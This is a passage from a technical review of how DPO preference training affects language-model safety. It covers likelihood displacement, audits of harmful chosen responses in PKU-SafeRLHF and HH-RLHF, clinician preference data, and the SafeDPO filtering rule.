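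$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

The vector $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. $H_w$ is the sum of these embeddings, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term measures how similar the two sums are, and the second subtracts the chosen sum's inner product with itself. As an invented example, suppose $H_w = (3, 1)$. A similar rejected response with $H_l = (3, 2)$ gives a score of $11 - 10 = 1$, while a dissimilar one with $H_l = (1, -2)$ gives $1 - 10 = -9$. The higher score predicts a larger drop in the chosen response's probability.

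The score also depends on response length. Nearly all inner products between embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. A length-normalised version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

To test the score, the researchers sorted pairs from two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and trained models with DPO on separate groups of 512 pairs. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the drops, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final embeddings.

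The score predicts whether the chosen response will lose probability, but not which responses will gain it. The theory has a formula for that too, but its coefficients are hard to interpret for ordinary text. Researchers therefore have to look at what the trained model writes to find out whether displacement makes it less safe.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues did this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals, they sampled two responses from the model and had another model judge whether each was a refusal. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

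After one pass of DPO over these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Before training, Llama had twice refused, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training to prefer one of these refusals to the other, it wrote the email. The training had no helpfulness goal, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the loss of safety.

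The researchers then compared three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, replacing the pairs with "gold" pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal, both labelled by humans, and keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
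| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on low-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term, even though the chosen responses still lost probability. This is probably because the two remedies teach different things. The SFT term makes particular refusals more likely, but most of the comparisons still pair one refusal with another, so they don't teach the model whether to refuse. The low-scoring pairs that filtering keeps more often contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so training on them favours refusing over complying. The probability lost by the chosen refusals may have gone largely to other refusals.

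Filtering also meant much less training, because it cut the training set from about 370 pairs to fewer than 20, less than a single batch of 32. A shorter run could explain why refusal rates didn't collapse, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusals fall again. The SFT comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers chose the strength of the SFT term that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

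### Imitation or displacement for both-unsafe pairs?

In imitation, a harmful chosen response gains probability. This experiment shows the opposite failure, displacement, in which a safe chosen response loses probability to harmful ones even if every label is correct. Adding an SFT term reduces displacement but worsens imitation. Removing pairs with high CHES scores should reduce both, because it tends to remove pairs of two harmful answers as well as pairs of two refusals.

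Pairs in which both responses are unsafe seem likely to cause displacement, since the two responses are often alike. To check whether such pairs could lower refusal rates on their own, Razin and colleagues trained each model on only the pairs in which neither response was a refusal. The chosen responses lost probability, and refusal rates fell much as they had with the full dataset.

This is the closest available evidence on pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and it suggests that displacement doesn't protect a model from harmful training data. The model became less likely to give the chosen answers but also refused less, so the probability presumably moved to other answers that complied. This supports the strong reading of the claim, but not imitation as the cause. The evidence is indirect because a non-refusal to an unsafe prompt isn't always harmful, and because a reward model, not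 an annotator judging harm, picked the chosen response.

The type of label may also matter. In the government-database pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness label favoured the shorter answer and the helpfulness label favoured the longer one. The ordinary CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so it would predict more displacement under the harmlessness label and a better chance that the chosen response gains probability under the helpfulness label. If that prediction is right, imitation is a greater risk when harmful responses are preferred for their helpfulness. Nobody appears to have tested this.

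*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives more reason to expect imitation. It proves that a DPO step makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. A harmful response that reliably beats an even worse one would meet this condition until the implied chance matched the true one. In that analysis, DPO does not update responses that never appear in the data, but in the single-token experiments with real networks, "Yes" gained probability from a comparison between "No" and "Never".

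Measurements on PKU-SafeRLHF favour displacement. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned eight base models on general instructions and then trained them on this dataset with several preference methods. They tracked the likelihood of chosen responses during the training of one of these models, Gemma-2, and found that it fell markedly under DPO. Many of those responses were probably harmful, since a GPT-4o-mini filter judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe in the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined.

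DPO nevertheless made the models much more resistant to harmful requests, although they also refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. These models had no earlier safety training that DPO could weaken, unlike the chat models in the SORRY-Bench experiment. The likelihood curves also don't show both-unsafe pairs separately from the rest. Chosen responses also became less likely under SafeDPO, which discards both-unsafe pairs, so those pairs cannot be the only cause of the decline. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, penalises movement away from the reference model on both responses. It avoided most of the decline and came close to DPO's resistance to harmful requests, so the gain in safety doesn't seem to depend on chosen responses becoming less likely.

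No known study from 2025 or 2026 tracks the log-probabilities of chosen responses separately for pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Some papers report only the margin, the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, which can grow even when the chosen response loses probability. A larger margin also doesn't always mean a safer model. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in half by how differently the model processed the two responses. Training on the half with the larger differences produced larger margins but slightly less safe models. With Mistral-7B, the gap in safety was 1.28% on one test and 4% on another.

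### When chosen responses gain probability but behaviour doesn't change

A rise in the chosen response's probability may not change what a model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first two used an earlier generation of the model. The first attempt, with ready-made preference pairs from an existing dataset, brought no improvement. The third trained the newer model on about 28,400 ready-made pairs.

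The second attempt is the most informative because the report includes the chosen response's implicit reward. The researchers paired refusals, marked as chosen, with harmful answers the model itself had given. A first round of 24 steps barely changed anything. After a second round of 153 steps, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly and the margin had reached 1.03. The chosen reward was +0.85, so the refusals had gained probability and displacement wasn't the problem. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

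With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 0.85 means that a typical chosen refusal had become about 4,900 times as likely as before. If the refusal is 30 tokens long and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about a third more likely. A refusal's first word that used to start 1 in 1,000 sampled responses would then start about 1.3 in 1,000.

Menezes and colleagues give a similar explanation. DPO scores each token of a response given the correct text before it, so the model can get better at continuing a refusal without becoming likely to start one. When it generates its own response, the first token largely determines whether it refuses, and this model had a strong tendency to comply. The test used only sixteen prompts, and a model that refused as many as one request in six could still refuse none of them about 5% of the time. Even so, the result is far from what one would expect from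 the training metrics.

After DPO failed, the researchers used SFT to train the newer model directly on refusals, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. Its refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful prompts rose from about 1–3% to 97.2%. The data and the amount of training differed from the DPO attempts, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. But it shows how strongly SFT can change a model's behaviour when the examples consistently show one kind of response, which is a reason to worry more about harmful chosen responses in SFT than in DPO. Under DPO, a harmful chosen response could gain as much probability as Manacá's refusals did and still almost never appear in the model's output.

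## How often chosen responses are harmful in safety datasets

The risk from imitation depends partly on how many harmful chosen responses a dataset contains. Three research groups have counted them in PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF. The main estimates for PKU-SafeRLHF range from 8% to 82%, and the two groups that examined both datasets disagree about which is worse.

| Dataset | Audit | Sample | Judge | Chosen responses judged harmful |
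|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Duan and colleagues | not stated | apparently the dataset's own labels | 47.08% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Duan and colleagues | not stated | Beaver classifier | 8.03% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 43,452 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Duan and colleagues | not stated | Beaver classifier | 33.88% |
| HH-RLHF, single-turn | *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 49,388 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 6.6% |
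| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Chehbouni and colleagues | about 4,200 conversations | the researchers themselves | 43.7% |

### PKU-SafeRLHF

Duan and colleagues sorted the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF into three categories: a safe response preferred to an unsafe one, two safe responses, and two unsafe responses. The three shares add up to 100%, so no unsafe response was preferred to a safe one, as the annotation rules require. The chosen response is therefore harmful only in the pairs with two unsafe responses, which make up 47.08% of the dataset. Duan and colleagues don't name the judge, but their phrase "marked as unsafe" suggests that they used the annotators' absolute safety labels.

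Chehbouni and colleagues report a similar figure for BeaverTails, where annotators labeled 45% of the preferred responses harmful. This is weak confirmation, because Duan and colleagues may have used largely the same data.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports a much higher share of harmful chosen responses. To select training pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify both responses in every pair. Their policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected ones as safe. Only 6,962 pairs, or 16.0%, had the safe chosen response and unsafe rejected response the researchers wanted.

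Those three percentages determine the full breakdown. The table shows it next to the one from Duan and colleagues, who also cite figures for the safety data Meta used to train Llama 2.

| Type of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF, Duan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini | Single-turn HH-RLHF, GPT-4o-mini | Llama 2 safety data, as cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 37.24% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 18% |
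| Both safe | 15.68% | 1.8% | 85.4% | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 47.08% | 81.9% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0% |

In the Llama 2 data, pairs in which both responses are unsafe outnumber pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one by about two to one, so the problem is not confined to academic datasets. Duan and colleagues worry that training on pairs of unsafe responses teaches a model little more than the stylistic differences between them.

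The bottom row shows that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF would rarely help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes the dataset's safety labels as "effectively inverted", but an unsafe response beat a safe one in only about 0.3% of the pairs. In nearly all the other pairs with a harmful chosen response, the rejected response was harmful too.

The paper's example of an inverted label also shows how difficult the judgements can be. A user asks how to hide a license plate so they can take petrol without paying. The chosen response is a muddled remark about hiding the plate in the trunk, and the rejected one asks whether anything would actually help. The researchers regard the chosen response as assistance with a crime, but another judge might see only a failed attempt to answer.

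The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against human judgement on 200 responses that their own models had given to harmful requests. Two of them labelled the responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. Its labels matched theirs on 93.0% of the responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had labelled an unsafe response safe. If it made the same kind of error on PKU-SafeRLHF, the true share of harmful chosen responses would be higher than 82.2%. However, the check didn't include any responses from that dataset, many of which come from older and less coherent models. Three other automated judges matched the human labels on 82% to 91% of the responses, so the choice of judge alone could shift an estimate by several percentage points.

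The estimates of 47% and 82% could both be right for their own samples. One apparently comes from human labels and the other from a language model's classifications. The data probably differ as well, since the second paper cites the 2024 version of PKU-SafeRLHF and doesn't explain how its researchers selected 43,452 pairs from it.

### The 8% estimate

The lowest estimate, 8.03% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, is harder to accept. Duan and colleagues obtained it with a moderation classifier that the Peking University group released alongside BeaverTails. Elsewhere in the paper, Duan and colleagues report that the same classifier flagged 40.71% of all responses in the dataset.

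Half of the responses are chosen and half are rejected, so to flag 40.71% of all responses, the classifier would have to flag about 73% of the rejected ones. But it flagged only 46.65% of the responses that annotators had labelled unsafe, and some rejected responses are safe. Given the pair categories above, these figures are consistent only if the classifier flagged nearly all of the safe rejected responses and almost none of the unsafe chosen ones.

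Results from the Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxic language, add to the doubt. It flagged 1.58% of the chosen responses and 1.61% of the whole dataset, so by this measure the chosen responses were about as toxic as the dataset overall. Duan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy between the two Beaver classifier counts, but they may have used different samples or inputs for each.

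Even without the discrepancy, the classifier would be a poor basis for an estimate, because it missed more than half of the responses that annotators had labelled unsafe. Perspective flagged only 3.01% of them. Duan and colleagues explain that Perspective mainly detects explicit toxicity and is poor at detecting unethical content that contains no abuse or violence. It would probably not flag calm, polite instructions for stealing documents.

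### HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has no absolute safety labels, so Chehbouni and colleagues developed three categories by reading 400 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless. They then labelled a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmlessness part of the dataset.

Of the chosen responses, 43.7% were judged harmful, meaning that the model had answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to do anything useful. For example, it had repeated the question, asked for more information or produced a string of symbols. The model had refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only the remaining 11.8%, the kind of response one would expect in a dataset for teaching harmlessness.

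In one conversation, a detective with no leads in a murder case wants to frame a homeless man who is already in jail. The rejected response suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The chosen response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from instead. A crowdworker could reasonably find the chosen response less harmful, but a model that imitates it still helps frame someone.

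The labels are subjective. Most conversations received one label, but the researchers labelled a further 400 twice and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, the model said it would prefer Black Lives Matter to be less confrontational, which one annotator considered harmful and another acceptable. The share in each category hardly changed between the two rounds, so the estimate of about 44% is more reliable than the label on any one conversation.

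That estimate may still overstate how often the chosen response itself is harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled conversations, and the two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the model's last reply. Some of the harm may be in earlier replies, which DPO treats as part of the prompt.

Chehbouni and colleagues also defined harm broadly. They accepted the crowdworkers' own ideas of what was harmful and checked only whether the model had engaged with the request. When they grouped the crowdworkers' prompts by topic, they found violence, theft, drugs, racist language and invasions of privacy, but also pranks and swear words. One group had no clear connection to harm and included a question about whether time flows only forward. A list of swear words could therefore count as a harmful response, as could instructions for a violent crime.

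Chehbouni and colleagues call this mixture a "safety bundle" and argue that its parts need different remedies. For instance, preventing a model from revealing someone's address may take different expertise from reducing social bias. Bundling also makes the 43.7% hard to interpret, because the figure includes both serious and trivial cases.

Closer curation seems to make harmful preferred responses less common. The researchers also read the 58 harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, which draws on the same Anthropic data. They judged 12% of the preferred responses harmful and 62% acceptable.

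### Why two audits rank the datasets in opposite order

The Beaver classifier flagged about four times as many chosen responses in HH-RLHF as in PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas GPT-4o-mini flagged about twelve times as many in PKU-SafeRLHF as in HH-RLHF. Replacing the doubtful 8.03% for PKU-SafeRLHF with the 47.08% from the pair categories removes much of this conflict. The figures from Duan and colleagues then also show a higher rate of harmful chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF (47%) than in HH-RLHF (34%).

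Most of the remaining disagreement is over HH-RLHF, where the estimates are 33.88% and 6.6%. The choice of subset probably explains much of the difference. About 73% of HH-RLHF consists of helpfulness comparisons, on subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, where few answers are harmful. If 43.7% of the chosen responses in the harmlessness part are harmful and none in the helpfulness part are, about 12% of all chosen responses are harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used only single-turn conversations, which end before the content can get worse, so its estimate of 6.6% is not surprising. Duan and colleagues' estimate of 33.88% seems high for the whole dataset but plausible for the harmlessness part alone, and they don't specify which they used.

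The judges also used different definitions of harm. The policy for GPT-4o-mini had four headings, while the BeaverTails annotators, whose labels belong to the same project as the classifier, checked each response against 14 categories. According to Duan and colleagues, the classifier also flags controversial topics and politics. Crowdworkers trying to provoke an early Anthropic model often raised such subjects, and the classifier might flag a clumsy reply about race or politics that didn't violate the narrower policy.

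The datasets also define the chosen response differently. In PKU-SafeRLHF it is the safer of the two, while in most of HH-RLHF it is the more helpful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses this difference to explain why GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. A simpler explanation, suggested by the pair breakdown, is that most prompts were harmless and both responses were safe in about 85% of pairs.

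The paper's example for HH-RLHF doesn't fit its explanation well either. A user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" rather than a refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harm. In that part of the dataset, the chosen response is supposed to be the less harmful one, so this choice is more likely an annotation mistake than a judgement about helpfulness.

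The PiKacHHU dataset combines the 10,931 pairs that remained after PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF were filtered, or 11.8% of the original 92,840. About 42% of the original pairs had a harmful chosen response and were removed. Another 46% were removed because both responses were safe. Such pairs are useless for teaching a model to avoid unsafe answers, but they pose no risk of harmful imitation. Most of the pairs removed from PKU-SafeRLHF had two unsafe responses, while most of those removed from HH-RLHF had two safe ones.

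### Preferred answers in medicine

Harmful chosen responses are unsurprising in datasets that people built by provoking models. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studies a very different setting, an online platform called MOOVE where clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. More than 730 clinicians in over 28 countries made the study's 26,804 comparisons, which cover answers from 13 models.

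Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers counted a rating of −1 or below as a failure, because such an answer could mislead or endanger a patient. The model with the highest preference score, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B was second from last in preference but failed in only 6.8%. These figures don't establish that GPT-OSS-120B is more dangerous, because the models answered different mixes of questions.

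The study has 5,168 comparisons in which one clinician rated both answers, which avoids that problem. The clinician preferred the answer with the lower harmlessness rating in only 4.0% of them. But in 46.0% the preferred answer's harmlessness rating was no higher than the other's, and in 19.8% the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. Most of these cases are ties, which could mean that both answers were good or both were bad. Elhassan and colleagues don't report how many of the preferred answers were failures.

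Their results by specialty allow a rough estimate for one task, interpreting electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), where 89.9% of the models' 1,226 answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If each answer appeared in equally many comparisons, at least 80% of the comparisons were between two failures, and in those a clinician could only prefer a bad answer. Most of the failed answers were inaccurate rather than harmful, as 86.9% of all answers failed on accuracy and 24.4% on harmlessness. Still, pairs with no acceptable answer can evidently arise without a hostile user when models are bad enough at a task.

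A preference for longer answers may make harmful choices more common. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, and long answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Length may not be the cause, since harder cases may call for longer answers. But the pattern resembles the government-database pair in PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the longer and more dangerous response was labeled more helpful.

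### Exposure and learning

These audits measure how much harmful text a training run would present as the better answer. They can't show what a model learns from that text, because that learning also depends on the training method, the starting model and the rest of the data.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models, none with extensive safety training, on the dataset they had audited. They found that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from the responses it was exposed to in training. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO, once using only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and once using the full dataset. They then measured how often each version refused the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark.

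| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness part only | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset | Safe prompts refused, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.08% | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.40% | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98% | 62.54% | 25.95% |

Adding the harmlessness part made all three models refuse far more often, even though 43.7% of its chosen conversations were harmful. The models also became less likely to produce toxic text on a separate test.

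Many of the refusals may result from training on the other large category, conversations in which the model had failed to answer. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model says it doesn't understand. When asked how to terminate a contract, the version of Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 large after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. The models seem to have imitated chosen responses, but this is clearer for the useless responses than for the harmful ones.

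The refusals were also uneven in a way that the number of harmful chosen responses would not have predicted. GPT-2 large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that used the word "older". Words for some minority groups appear more often in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and the model may have learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of danger.

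The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful responses, because every run that used the harmlessness part also included them. Training on only the acceptable and unhelpful conversations might have produced more or fewer refusals.

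## Experiments that remove or relabel pairs with a harmful chosen response

Training a model on the same preference data with and without the harmful chosen responses is the most direct test of their effect. Xu et al. and Kim et al. both did this with DPO on PKU safety data. Without the harmful chosen responses, the safety rate was 9 percentage points higher in one experiment and 12 points higher in the other. Imitation may not explain the whole difference, because removing a pair also removes its rejected response and changes the mix of remaining comparisons.

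### Removing pairs with two unsafe responses

Xu and colleagues used a release of SafeRLHF with just over 30,000 comparisons, each with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They merged the two labels into a single preference by choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The chosen response is therefore harmful only when both responses are.

They trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset and then ran DPO on the merged preferences. In later runs, they added SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF before DPO, and then removed two kinds of pairs. Two evaluation models from SafeRLHF's developers, neither used in training, scored the results. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a safety-trained model from the same developers. Lower harm scores are better.

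| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 | 1.50 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 | −0.97 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 | −3.50 |
| The same, without both-unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 2.46 | −4.88 |
| The same, also without both-safe pairs | 95.8% | −2.86 | −6.82 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 | −5.23 |
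| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 | −11.07 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 | −12.08 |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 | −12.33 |

The filters appear to be cumulative. Each DPO row before the iterative ones adds a step to the row above, and Xu and colleagues reuse the scores from the run with both filters as their main DPO result for this dataset. That run therefore used only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

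Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, cutting unsafe responses by about a third. This supports the weak reading of the claim.

The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that training on both-unsafe pairs makes a model less safe than it was before. Plain DPO with these pairs included raised the Alpaca model's safety rate from 41.6% to 55.4%. The run that followed SFT on safe responses probably improved on its starting point too, which may be the SFT version of Llama 2 that Xu and colleagues elsewhere list with a safety rate of 52.1%. However, neither model was very safe to begin with, which limited how much safety it could lose.

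Something other than reduced imitation could explain the 9-point gain. Removing the both-safe pairs raised the safety rate by another 15 points, although those pairs contain no harmful response to imitate. Neither both-safe nor both-unsafe pairs compare safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, so removing either kind makes such comparisons a larger share of the training data, which could improve safety by itself.

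A better test would remove some of the both-unsafe pairs from one copy of the dataset and the same number of both-safe pairs from another. The two copies would be the same size and contain the same number of comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response. If the first copy still produced a safer model, that would be stronger evidence that the both-unsafe pairs make models less safe.

The two filters had opposite effects on helpfulness. Removing the both-unsafe pairs raised the score from −1.62 to 2.46. In those pairs the merged label favours the less harmful response, which is often the vaguer one, so training on them may have discouraged detailed answers. Removing the both-safe pairs then lowered the score to −2.86. These were the only pairs in which the merged label favoured the more helpful response, and Xu and colleagues warn against discarding too much good data.

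Iterative DPO reached a higher safety rate by replacing the fixed dataset with newly generated answers. The model trained on safe responses generated the answers, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the result. Each later round used the latest model both to generate answers and as the reference model. The chosen response can still be unsafe, but pairs of two unsafe answers should become rarer as the model improves. If failures were independent, a model with a safety rate of 86.7% would give two unsafe answers to the same prompt about 2% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, so the true share is probably higher.

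PPO matched iterative DPO on safety and was much more helpful. Its safety rate reached 99.5% even without SFT on safe responses. If its reward model learned from the unfiltered pairs, the pairs with two unsafe responses did little damage to PPO's safety. That would fit the earlier argument that a reward model can learn to favour refusals on some prompts and apply the same preference to others.

### Deriving a rule to keep, swap or discard pairs

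Xu and colleagues' merged labels already put safe responses ahead of unsafe ones. Helpfulness labels often don't, and simply deleting a pair whose rejected response is safe wastes a useful comparison. SafeDPO, the method that Kim and colleagues developed at LG AI Research, swaps the two responses in such a pair and discards only pairs in which both are unsafe. They derive the rule from a strict safety constraint:

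$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } c(x,y) \le 0 \text{ for every response } \pi \text{ can give}$$

The function $r$ scores helpfulness, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model. The cost $c$ is above zero for an unsafe response. The strict constraint allows no unsafe responses. Earlier methods usually limit the *average* cost, so a model can still give some unsafe responses if enough of the others are safe.

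To build the constraint into the reward, Kim and colleagues assign minus infinity to every unsafe response:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best policy then has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with $r_c$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r_c(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

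The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so this policy never gives an unsafe response. In the earlier example with two harmful responses, A and B, and a refusal, C, the policy always refuses.

A large finite penalty would do nearly as well. Suppose that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta$ on every prompt, and that the goal is to keep the probability of an unsafe response below $\epsilon$. Kim and colleagues prove that a penalty $K$ is sufficient if

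$$K \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.10. If $\beta = 0.1$, rewards span one point and at most 1% of responses may be unsafe, the required penalty is about 1.68. If the reference model refused only once in a thousand responses, the required penalty would be about 2.15. The derivation requires the model to have some chance of responding safely, which Kim and colleagues consider a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible.

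The new reward also determines how to treat each preference pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response beats an unsafe one with probability 1, whichever is more helpful. Between two safe responses, the original helpfulness preference still applies. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ equal to 1 for an unsafe chosen or rejected response and 0 for a safe one, the rule is:

$$T(x,y_w,y_l) = \begin{cases} (x,y_w,y_l) & \text{if } h_w = 0 \\ (x,y_l,y_w) & \text{if } h_w = 1 \text{ and } h_l = 0 \\ \text{discard} & \text{if } h_w = h_l = 1 \end{cases}$$

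When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the Bradley-Terry formula would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. Kim and colleagues argue that these pairs contribute nothing to the objective because the best policy gives both responses zero probability.

This is true of the best policy, but a model in training still gives both responses some probability. Discarding the pair of A and B removes both the push towards B and the push away from A. If the prompt has no other pair, whether the model refuses depends on what it learns from other prompts.

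SafeDPO's rule uses a helpfulness preference and an absolute safety label for each response, but no ranking by harmlessness. This is a practical advantage because harmlessness rankings are less reliable. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on them much less often than on the absolute labels.

### The safety margin

Kim and colleagues worried that swapping alone would suppress unsafe responses too gradually. They added a margin $\Delta$ to the loss, where the tildes mark responses and safety labels after any swap:

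$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(\tilde y_w) - \beta \log \rho(\tilde y_l) - (\tilde h_l - \tilde h_w)\Delta\big)\Big]$$

The margin term is zero when both responses are safe. When a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one, the term increases the gap needed to make the loss small. With $\Delta = 10$, the value in the main experiments, the weight on such a pair starts at 0.99995 instead of one half, and it doesn't fall to one half until the difference in implicit reward reaches 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a change of 100 in log-odds, or about 0.25 in log-probability per token if both responses are 200 tokens long.

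Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, because that policy already gives unsafe responses zero probability. *BSO* (2026), which describes a competing method, calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original objective. Both descriptions are accurate, because the proof covers only the ideal case and doesn't show how large the margin should be or whether it helps in a limited training run.

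Safety rates stayed high for every margin from 0 to 20, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful. A very large margin keeps the weight near 1, so training continues to lower the probability of the unsafe response at almost full strength. This resembles DPO without the weight, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate.

### Filtering compared with swapping

For their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a Llama 2-based reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training records. The resulting model was the starting point and reference model for every DPO variant. One variant used the helpfulness labels and another used the harmlessness labels. A third, DPO-SAFEBETTER, used the helpfulness labels but removed every pair with an unsafe chosen response. They included it to isolate the effect of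 filtering.

Each trained model answered about 800 test prompts. The table gives safety rates according to three automated judges. Two are cost models from the Peking University group, and the third is GPT-4, which scored each response from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

| Model | Newer cost model | Older cost model | GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
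|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 45.5% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 0.0 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 36.0% | 43.4% | 10.0 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 50.5% | 48.9% | 58.7% | 9.0 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 73.0% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
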